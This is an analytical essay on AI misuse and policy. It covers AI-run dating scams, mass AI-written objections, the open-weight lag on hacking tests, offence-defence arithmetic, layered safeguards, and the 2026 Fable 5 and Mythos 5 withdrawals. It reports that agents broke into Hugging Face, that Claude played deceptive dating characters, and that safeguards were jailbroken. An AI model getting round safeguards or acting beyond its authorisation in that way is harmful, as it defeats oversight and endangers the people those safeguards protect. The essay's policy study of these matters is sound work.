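By the same formula, scammers would lose money contacting the unlikely victims if each attempt cost more than $2, or if banks and filters stopped more than three-quarters of the scams that would otherwise have succeeded. Making it slightly more expensive to open a fake account could protect many people. The likely victims would still be profitable to target, so they need stronger protection, such as a bank that delays unusual payments.

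Anthropic's report describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps. The apps promised conversations with real people, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI characters. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages, or up to 94 per person. Users had to buy virtual coins to keep talking. AI had removed most of the labour cost, but the studio still paid real people to make video calls, because a suspicious user might ask for one and the chatbot could not make it.

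Claude almost never refused to play the character, and it stayed in character when some users told it about serious illness or distress. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that the user thought the character was human. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. An app store or a payment company can see where the money goes, so it is better placed to notice misuse.

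OpenAI found a smaller scheme that took more from each victim. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports that swindlers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, then pressed the men to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thought the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other users posed as law firms and offered to help people who had lost money to fraud.

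Safeguards on the main chatbots have not been much of an obstacle. In September 2025 the news agency Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, asked six leading chatbots to write scam emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first but often complied when given a simple excuse. When the testers sent some of the emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% clicked on a link. The test showed that somebody with no experience, or with poor English, could produce a usable scam email in minutes. It didn't show how many of the people who clicked would have lost money, or that AI writes better scams than an experienced swindler.

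Official figures don't yet measure how much AI has added to fraud. Americans told the FBI they lost $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, up from $12.5 billion in 2023. But reported losses had already roughly tripled between 2019 and 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, as swindlers moved into cryptocurrency and social media. The totals don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, and many victims never report the crime. AI is probably making fraud worse because it makes attempts much cheaper, but nobody knows whether it accounts for a tenth of the recent increase or most of it.

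### Petitions, objections and lawsuits

Campaigners who want something from a public body may only need to get existing supporters to act, not change anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and give their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

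The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the arguments that changed opinions most were the least effective at getting signatures. An effect on existing supporters suits a group with a minority cause, which may have thousands of sympathisers who have never done anything about it. The researchers paid people to have the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether people would do so unpaid. But a campaign group already has its sympathisers' email addresses, so it should find an audience more easily than a stranger with a political argument would.

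AI can also write what the supporters send. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He submitted them through a federal website, and they made up more than half of all comments on the plan. When he later asked people to pick out the machine-written comments, they did no better than chance. Weiss was testing the system, and he told officials and withdrew the comments.

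Officials faced floods of comments before language models could write well. In 2017 the American telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments about its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many were copies of the same few letters, which a clerk can sort fairly quickly. AI can make every letter different, so someone has to read each one to find out whether it contains anything new.

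The Guardian reported in November 2025 that residents in Britain can pay £45 for Objector, an AI service that searches a planning application for grounds to oppose it and writes the objection. Its founders, a couple in Kent, built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing plans for a mosque near their home. A planning lawyer told the newspaper that his firm had seen AI-written objections that cited earlier decisions that did not exist.

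The burden on a council could grow quickly. Suppose an officer needs 15 minutes to read an objection and decide whether it raises a valid point. Forty objections take ten hours, and 400 take 100 hours, or nearly three working weeks. If one in ten of the 400 also cites a legal decision that takes an hour to check, that adds 40 hours. Each objection may have taken its sender five minutes. The objectors may also want the delay, since a developer paying interest on a loan can't wait forever. Lawsuits and complaints to regulators can have the same effect, because someone has to answer even the weak ones.

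There is also a strong argument for making it easier to object or complain. Developers have always had planning consultants and lawyers, and neighbours can now get something similar for £45. A tenant who writes poorly can send her landlord's regulator a clear complaint, and a person who can't afford a solicitor can at least set out a claim. A council ought to know if 400 people really do object to a building. The increase in objections is not necessarily excessive, since the earlier number may have been low only because complaining was difficult.

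This argument is convincing for people with one complaint each. It is weaker for organisations with hundreds, because appeals follow the same arithmetic as fraud. Suppose a tax appeal with a weak case has a 10% chance of saving $1,000, so it is worth $100. Nobody would pay a professional adviser $2,000 to file it, but anyone would gain on average by paying $20 for an AI agent to do so. A homeowner can now send one appeal. A company with 200 buildings can send 200 and gain $16,000 on average, while the tribunal spends weeks on cases that mostly deserve to fail.

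A fee of $100 per appeal would make weak cases unprofitable. It would also deter homeowners with good cases but no savings, unless the tribunal waived the fee for people on low incomes or refunded it to those who won. Officials could also stop treating the number of comments as evidence. If they consider only whether a comment raises a new point, people gain nothing by sending more versions of an old one, and officials can use AI to group similar comments. That wouldn't work for petitions, which are meant to show how many people support something, so officials would have to check that the people who signed are real and know what they have signed.

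Knowing that the people are real may not be enough either. Anthropic reported that an operator used Claude to write testimony about the war in Sudan for two named people to give to the UN Human Rights Council. It linked the operator with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator borrowed the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and kept any mention of the Emirates out of both speeches. Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether anyone delivered the testimony. An identity check would have found two real people, so the council would also have needed to ask who wrote their speeches and who was paying.

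## How long the leading developers stay ahead, and who gains from the interval

First-mover advantage usually lasts only until others catch up. Researchers can partly measure how long that takes using the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it.

### Measuring the lag

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave both kinds of model the same tests, found the closed model that an open one matched, and counted the months between their release dates. One test consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest would suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience.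 AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In one, The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | The 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Matches Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Matches Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
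| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Matches Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months for the best open-weight model on each test, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's model was more than seven months behind on the long attack, because Sonnet 4.5 was not a frontier model for hacking even when it was new.

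The lag is probably greater on long attacks because each step adds another chance to fail. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time completes all of them in about 19% of attempts, and one that gets each right 90% of the time does so in about 3%. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also attributes the remaining gap more to difficulty keeping a long operation on course than to gaps in security knowledge. But AISI treats its own result on long attacks as weaker evidence, because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled through poor hacking or poor planning.

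AISI also warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. Open-weight models matched it within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a closed model, in June. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a lag of four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held" while the hacking ability available to everyone has risen.

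On one of these ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. Kimi refused none of the tests, and each of its successful attacks cost about $42.

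Other researchers get different lags with different tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general ability and has a separate index for hacking. It publishes its estimates in *Open-weight models*, and Barry describes the hacking estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine tests whose questions are public with eight whose questions are secret.

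| Estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | about 4 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret tests | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows may differ because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. If so, the secret tests better measure how open-weight models handle unfamiliar work, and the usual figure of a few months understates the leading developers' lead.

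A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general intelligence, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). The best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could say how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score.

### What a few months are worth

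If ability doubles every d months, a developer that is L months ahead of another has a model 2^(L/d) times as capable. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, attributes to AISI an estimate that models' ability to hack unaided doubles about every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lead would make the leader's model 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8, times as capable at hacking. A seven-month lead would make it about 2.8 times as capable, and a ten-month lead, the longest in AISI's range for 2025, about 4.4 times.

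These ratios are a rough calculation, not a finding by AISI. They assume that ability grows steadily, that open-weight and closed models improve at the same pace, and that the lag and the doubling time describe the same kind of task. The jump in April shows that growth isn't steady.

The ratio is also a poor guide to any particular crime. GPT-6 Astra took over the secured network Zero Energy, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 could not. Breaking into a network like that requires one of the newest closed models, at least for now, though breaking into one with weak passwords does not. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier in 2027.

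A developer's real lead is longer than the lag, because the lag is counted from a closed model's release and the developer has the model before then. As a hypothetical example, if a company uses a model privately for three months, leads of four and seven months become seven and ten, and the ratios rise from 1.8 and 2.8 to 2.8 and 4.4. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI also suspects the true gap is longer for this reason. Outsiders can rarely check how long a company has used a model before releasing it.

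### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Distillation lets a follower learn from the leader's finished model. The follower sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This takes much less compute than finding good answers by trial and error. But a follower can copy only what it can get the model to output, so a developer that keeps its best model private protects it from distillation.

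Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did comparatively badly at hacking. That would make sense if Anthropic's safeguards blocked many answers about hacking, leaving little to copy. The test results fit the accusation but don't prove it, since a company that had focused less on hacking would get similar results.

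Followers also learn by reading published research and hiring the leader's staff. Theft is faster still, because someone who copies a closed model's weights has the whole model at once. The leader then stays ahead only if it already has something better.

Catching up takes far less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 calculations to train GPT-5, though it calls this figure speculative. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24, a little under a tenth as many, to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, and the two scored 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. This fits Helen Toner's argument that any fixed level of ability soon becomes cheap. A company with ten times as many chips can't stop others from matching its existing models, but it can run more experiments and train its next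 model sooner.

As Davidson and colleagues warn, AI that does AI research could lengthen a lead much more. If a leader is four months ahead and starts progressing twice as fast as its followers, after a year it will have made 24 months of progress at the old pace while they have made 12, and its lead will be 16 months. The measured lag hasn't grown this way, but the measurements cover only models that outsiders can test, and followers may be using AI to speed up their research too.

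### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

Bostrom and others have argued over whether an early lead in AI would last. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when a temporary lead in AGI becomes one that a rival can no longer close by its own efforts. He calls this a decisive economic advantage. It concerns income rather than military force, and he doesn't claim that it would let a country dominate others.

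The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can replace human workers completely. It tracks the leader's advantages in AI quality, AI adoption, and hardware. The leader has a head start of 3 to 24 months. After that, its advantages fade as the follower imitates it, unless those advantages reinforce each other quickly enough.

The simplest version assumes plenty of hardware. Let x be the leader's advantage in quality and z its advantage in use, both on a logarithmic scale. In slightly simplified notation, they change each year like this:

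- change in x = βz − ax
- change in z = ρx − bz

Here a and b are the rates at which the two advantages fade, β measures how much developers learn from wide use, and ρ measures how much an improvement in AI increases use. If x stayed constant, z would settle at ρx/b. Learning from use would then add βρx/b to x each year, while imitation would subtract ax. The lead therefore grows if βρ is greater than ab and disappears if βρ is smaller.

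| Sytsma's example | Fading (ab) | Reinforcement (βρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress hits a wall | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 | The lead disappears |
| Use and quality drive each other | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | The lead grows |

A lead can also grow when hardware is scarce. The richer economy buys more chips, which let it use more AI, learn more from it and become richer still. A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, but can end up keeping the follower out. A lead in quality can also grow by itself if better AI speeds up AI research.

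Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing them at random from wide ranges. The lead tended to disappear in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start made gaps this large more common. With fast investment, they appeared in 46% of runs with a 3-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. But the share of runs in which the lead tended to disappear hardly changed. In this model, whether a lead fades or can become permanent depends more on the strength of the feedback than on the length of the head start.

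AI sped up its own improvement in 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap. This is partly because the ranges Sytsma chose made such self-reinforcement common. He let the rate governing the quality lead vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any positive value means self-reinforcement, so about five in eight of all runs included it. He warns that the results aren't forecasts. They are mainly useful for showing which assumptions matter.

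He also tested what would happen if, once the leader was five times as rich, a follower cut off the leader's supplies of advanced chips and limited its hardware investment. A medium-strength version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 6% of the runs where AI improved itself, but in 67.5% of the others. Acting earlier usually worked better, so a government that waited for proof that a lead had become permanent could act too late.

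The fairly steady lag between open-weight and closed models is evidence against strong feedback so far, but only weak evidence, because Sytsma's model is about whole economies using AI that can do any job. The model also does not determine who benefits within the leading economy. Sytsma notes that this would depend on who owned the AI, so a country could pull far ahead while a few shareholders or officials kept most of the gain.

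### When better tools help attackers, and when they help defenders

A lead in hacking ability can protect people or harm them, depending on who has it. The offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. It compares the problem to building a wall along a border. If the defender can afford only half a wall, attackers go round it. If both sides double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the extra money helps the attackers little.

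They apply the same idea to software. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds A of them and the defenders find D, with neither side's discoveries affecting the other's. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defenders have missed it, and they miss a proportion (N − D)/N. The attacker can therefore expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. With ten flaws in total and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

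| Flaws found by each side | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

Better tools for finding software flaws help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvements help defenders, because they have already found most of the flaws attackers could use. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern to hold under more realistic assumptions, but say the short-run effect of automated tools is unclear. If similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, that favours defenders, who can fix the flaws that attackers also find. Programmers also keep adding new flaws, and defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers add them to come out clearly ahead.

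The same formula shows why the interval matters. Suppose a new model raises the number of flaws a user can find from two to eight.

| Who has the new model | Usable flaws the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.6 |
| Only the defenders | 0.4 |
| Only the attacker | 6.4 |
| Both | 1.6 |

In this illustrative example, the attacker returns to his starting position once everyone has the model. Most of the gains and losses come in the months before then. Defenders who get the model first can use that time to fix flaws permanently, while an attacker who gets it first can steal data, which can't be undone.

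Under the formula, a flaw counts as harmless once defenders have found it, but they still have to write a fix and get people to install it. Fixes for the Firefox web browser become public before the updated browser reaches its users. In an October 2026 study listed by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attacks that needed only one click by the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster can therefore give attackers more clues unless updates also go out faster.

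Some writers think people put too much faith in calculations like these. *You don't understand the offense defense balance* argues that no technology has a fixed balance between offense and defense, and that its effects depend mostly on politics and on how rivals respond to each other. For software, the balance does seem to depend heavily on what defenders do with their time.

### Anthropic's head start for defenders

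In spring 2026, Anthropic tried to use its lead to help defenders. Its Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead of releasing it to everyone, so they could look for flaws in important software before criminals had a model that could find the same ones.

The selected defenders had a few months before similar AI help was available without safeguards, depending on how reliable an attacker needs a model to be. AISI attributes April's jump in hacking ability to two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, but could still filter what its customers did with it. By late July, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that an open-weight model had completed the same range, though on average it got only about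 halfway.

How many flaws they fixed in those months, and how many users installed the fixes in that time, matters more than how many flaws they found. A browser maker can send an update to most of its users within days, but a factory may have to stop production to install one. A short head start therefore protects people with modern, well-maintained systems much better than it protects small organisations.

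The programme also let a private company decide who became safer first. A chosen software firm could repair its products while a smaller competitor waited. It could also look for flaws in the competitor's product and not disclose them. This would be a self-interested use of the interval, though it might be lawful if the firm never exploited the flaws. Governments can also change who benefits. Martin reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, although foreign hospitals and power companies face the same attackers as American ones.

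An alternative would be to give everyone the model at once. Based on the figures in the last table, the attacker would then have 1.6 usable flaws immediately, compared with 0.4 if defenders had exclusive access first. But the lower figure assumes that the defenders with access look after all the software that matters. If they cover only half of it, their early access does not make the other half any safer.

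### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders got more help from an open-weight model than from closed models, which reportedly refused to assist them.

Such refusals are consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' warning that filters strict enough to stop attackers also block defenders. To understand a break-in, a defender has to show a model the intruder's code and ask where the intruder could go next, and those requests look much like those of someone planning an attack.

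The agents belonged to one of the companies at the frontier, while the defenders had to rely on the kind of model that trails the frontier by several months. Closed models were available to the public, but Hugging Face could not benefit from them when it needed to. Supporters of open release can fairly say that published weights were still available in an emergency. Supporters of restriction can reply that Hugging Face would have been better off with a stronger closed model and prior permission to use it for defence.

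Nobody can tell from one incident how much better Hugging Face would have done with a frontier model. Reading records of a break-in is often easier than carrying one out, so a model a few months old may be good enough for much of a defender's work. The attack was also unusual because no criminal had planned it, but it shows that a developer's own agents can be the attackers while the developer is ahead.

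### Why biology is different

A software company can remove a flaw from millions of computers with one update, but no comparable update can protect people from a biological virus. If Amodei is right that defending against a new virus takes years even in the best case, a lead of four to seven months is too short to develop a vaccine against each new threat.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's hopeful result for software also depends on defenders being able to find most of the flaws. A program has a limited number of flaws, and each one stays fixed once patched. In biology, an attacker could change a pathogen so that an existing vaccine no longer worked, which would be like adding new flaws to a program after everyone had installed the update. More investment on both sides might then keep favouring the attacker for a long time.

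Measures such as clean indoor air and checks on DNA orders protect more broadly than fixing a single weakness, but they too take longer than a few months to put in place.

The lag may also be different in biology. AISI says its measurements for hacking can't be applied to other abilities. An open-weight model might take longer to match a closed one at guiding laboratory work, or it might catch up sooner if the relevant knowledge is already in published papers. Until someone measures the lag in biology, a health ministry can't count on having seven months.

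## Whether limits on closed models work, and whom they shut out

A lead of a few months gives defenders time to prepare only if the developer can keep attackers from using its model until the defenders are ready. The developer of a closed model can at least try to do this. In 2019, before OpenAI sold access to any model, it tried the cruder method of making everyone wait for access.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

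In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in fairly convincing English. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only the weights of a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August. In November it published the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

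In August, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of it, trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The smaller versions were also good enough for some of the uses OpenAI had worried about. In October, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write his comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan.

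OpenAI's delay in releasing the full version of GPT-2 gave universities time to study the smaller versions and gave the company time to work on detecting machine-written text. But the full release caused no obvious disaster, and critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as a false alarm. That is a fair judgement of GPT-2, which was weak by later standards, but it is little evidence of whether delaying a dangerous model would be worthwhile. The episode showed that a developer can't hold back an ability for long if others can afford to reproduce it, and that withholding the best version doesn't prevent harm that a weaker version can do.

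OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through its own service.

### Six layers of control

| Layer | Whom it stops | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals: the model declines harmful requests. | Impulsive or unskilled people who ask plainly. | The model also turns away some novelists, nurses and security staff. |
| Filters: smaller AI systems check requests and answers, and block dangerous ones. | People who have talked the model out of refusing. | Blocked or slower answers, mostly in fields such as programming and biology. |
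| Account monitoring and bans: the developer looks for patterns across conversations. | Persistent misusers, including those who split a plan into innocent-looking requests. | Less privacy, and some wrongful bans. |
| Identity checks: users prove who they are. | Banned users who come back under another name, and people afraid of being traced. | People without documents can't get in, and dissidents lose their anonymity. |
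| Trusted access: only users with a verified identity and purpose get the strongest or least filtered models. | Anyone who can't show a legitimate purpose. | Small organisations wait, or never get in. |
| Withdrawal: the developer switches the model off. | Every misuser who depended on that model. | Every honest user loses it too. |

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how the first three layers work together. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests about hacking. While the model writes an answer, filters check it for dangerous help with hacking or biology. They can pause a suspicious answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. A flagged request can also lead to a review of the customer's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security researcher who uses the same technical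 terms.

A company can review past conversations only if it keeps them. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this has "real costs for us with customers". A law firm or a clinic may have good reasons not to want its questions stored.

Monitoring and identity checks matter because attackers can keep trying. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of success. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%, but only if the person can't open another account.

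Filters also block many honest requests, because honest users vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose people send ten million requests about computer security in a day, and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker. A filter that catches 99% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the others will stop 990 dangerous requests and about 200,000 honest ones. Blocking about 200 honest requests to stop one dangerous one is reasonable if the attacker wants to make a pathogen, but not if he wants to write a scam email.

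*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests it knows are probably harmless. This creates a "safety margin", so someone who gets slightly past the filters still doesn't reach the dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

These layers can stop only uses that a developer is willing to forbid. A company filing hundreds of weak tax appeals would pass every layer, including an identity check.

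### How well the layers hold

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow jailbreak works for a particular answer or task, while a universal one works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Determined testers have found both kinds in leading models.

The safeguards have become harder to beat, though. In early 2025 Anthropic published a test of new filters against 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of customers' ordinary requests by only about 0.4 percentage points, but raised computing costs by nearly a quarter. Anthropic then invited the public to try to beat the filters. Within a week, four of the 339 participants had got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

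AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Its experts took about ten minutes to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop most impulsive people and many amateurs, but not a patient group that could hire an expert or copy a method somebody else had found.

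Safeguards are also uneven, because companies protect most heavily against the dangers they fear most. GAO's investigators got past all four leading services when they asked about conventional attacks, but Fable 5's protections against hacking held up better. Anthropic, two governments and several private organisations tested them for thousands of hours before release, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually, and thought no company could make a model completely resistant.

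Most of these results come from companies that sell the models. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but that figure doesn't show how safe the model became. A government tester could provide a more independent judgement, and Anthropic writes that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed Fable 5's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". But the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*), so the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of what the researchers thought.

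### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on frontier models. He told the National Security Agency and other agencies to set a classified threshold of hacking ability, above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". Developers could voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The final order states that nothing in its section on releases authorises mandatory licensing.

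A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of defenders under Project Glasswing, the trusted-access programme that Anthropic had begun with Mythos Preview.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

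The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own small models.

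If those tests are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic was judging its own product and badly wanted it back on sale. Officials may also have worried less about what the Amazon researchers had obtained than about what a better version of the technique might yield. The government hasn't published an explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether that was the concern.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks.

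### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that, at the government's request, OpenAI first gave access to about 20 organisations that officials had approved. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. It was unclear how officials chose the organisations.

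OpenAI agreed to the limit but objected to making such limits normal practice, because they keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from others. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

| Limit | Who went without | For how long | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | All its users, in every country | 19 days | A filter against one known technique, and closer cooperation with government testers |
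| Withdrawal of Mythos 5 | The defenders Anthropic had chosen | 14 days for some American organisations, longer for other partners | The same cooperation |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 organisations | About two weeks | More time to test the model and its safeguards |

Two or three weeks is short compared with the four to seven months that open-weight models took to catch up at hacking. That time could still be useful if testers found a serious fault, and the new filter for Fable 5 was a small but real improvement. But attackers could keep using other models in the meantime, while defenders lost the one Anthropic had prepared for them. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also points to the harm to universities, banks and health systems, which learned that the government could, without warning, switch off a supplier they relied on, and that nobody had written down how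 to get it back.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now effectively licenses frontier models. He made the case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the think tank published in August, and again in Lawfare in October. Trump's order ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department forced a leading company to withdraw its best models. OpenAI saw this happen, and two weeks later it accepted a limit on its own launch and waited for officials to clear a wider one. Conner thinks these steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did.

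A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its limited launch as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's case. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

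His conclusion isn't only partisan, since *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. Companies seem to see it similarly. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) quotes no executive by name but reports a view among executives that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged afterwards. The clearest evidence that the review is voluntary would be a leading company declining a request and suffering no consequences.

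Whether the system is voluntary also has legal consequences. Just Security, a website on national security law, explains that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But if a company accepts a request, the matter never reaches a court. Informal pressure can therefore achieve much of what licensing would, without the hearings, published rules and rights of appeal that Congress would probably attach to a licence.

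The agencies finished their framework around the start of August and kept it secret. People who had heard officials describe it told Ramkumar that it covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight ones. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists questions that were still open in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its release and, unlike CAISI, was still publishing results.

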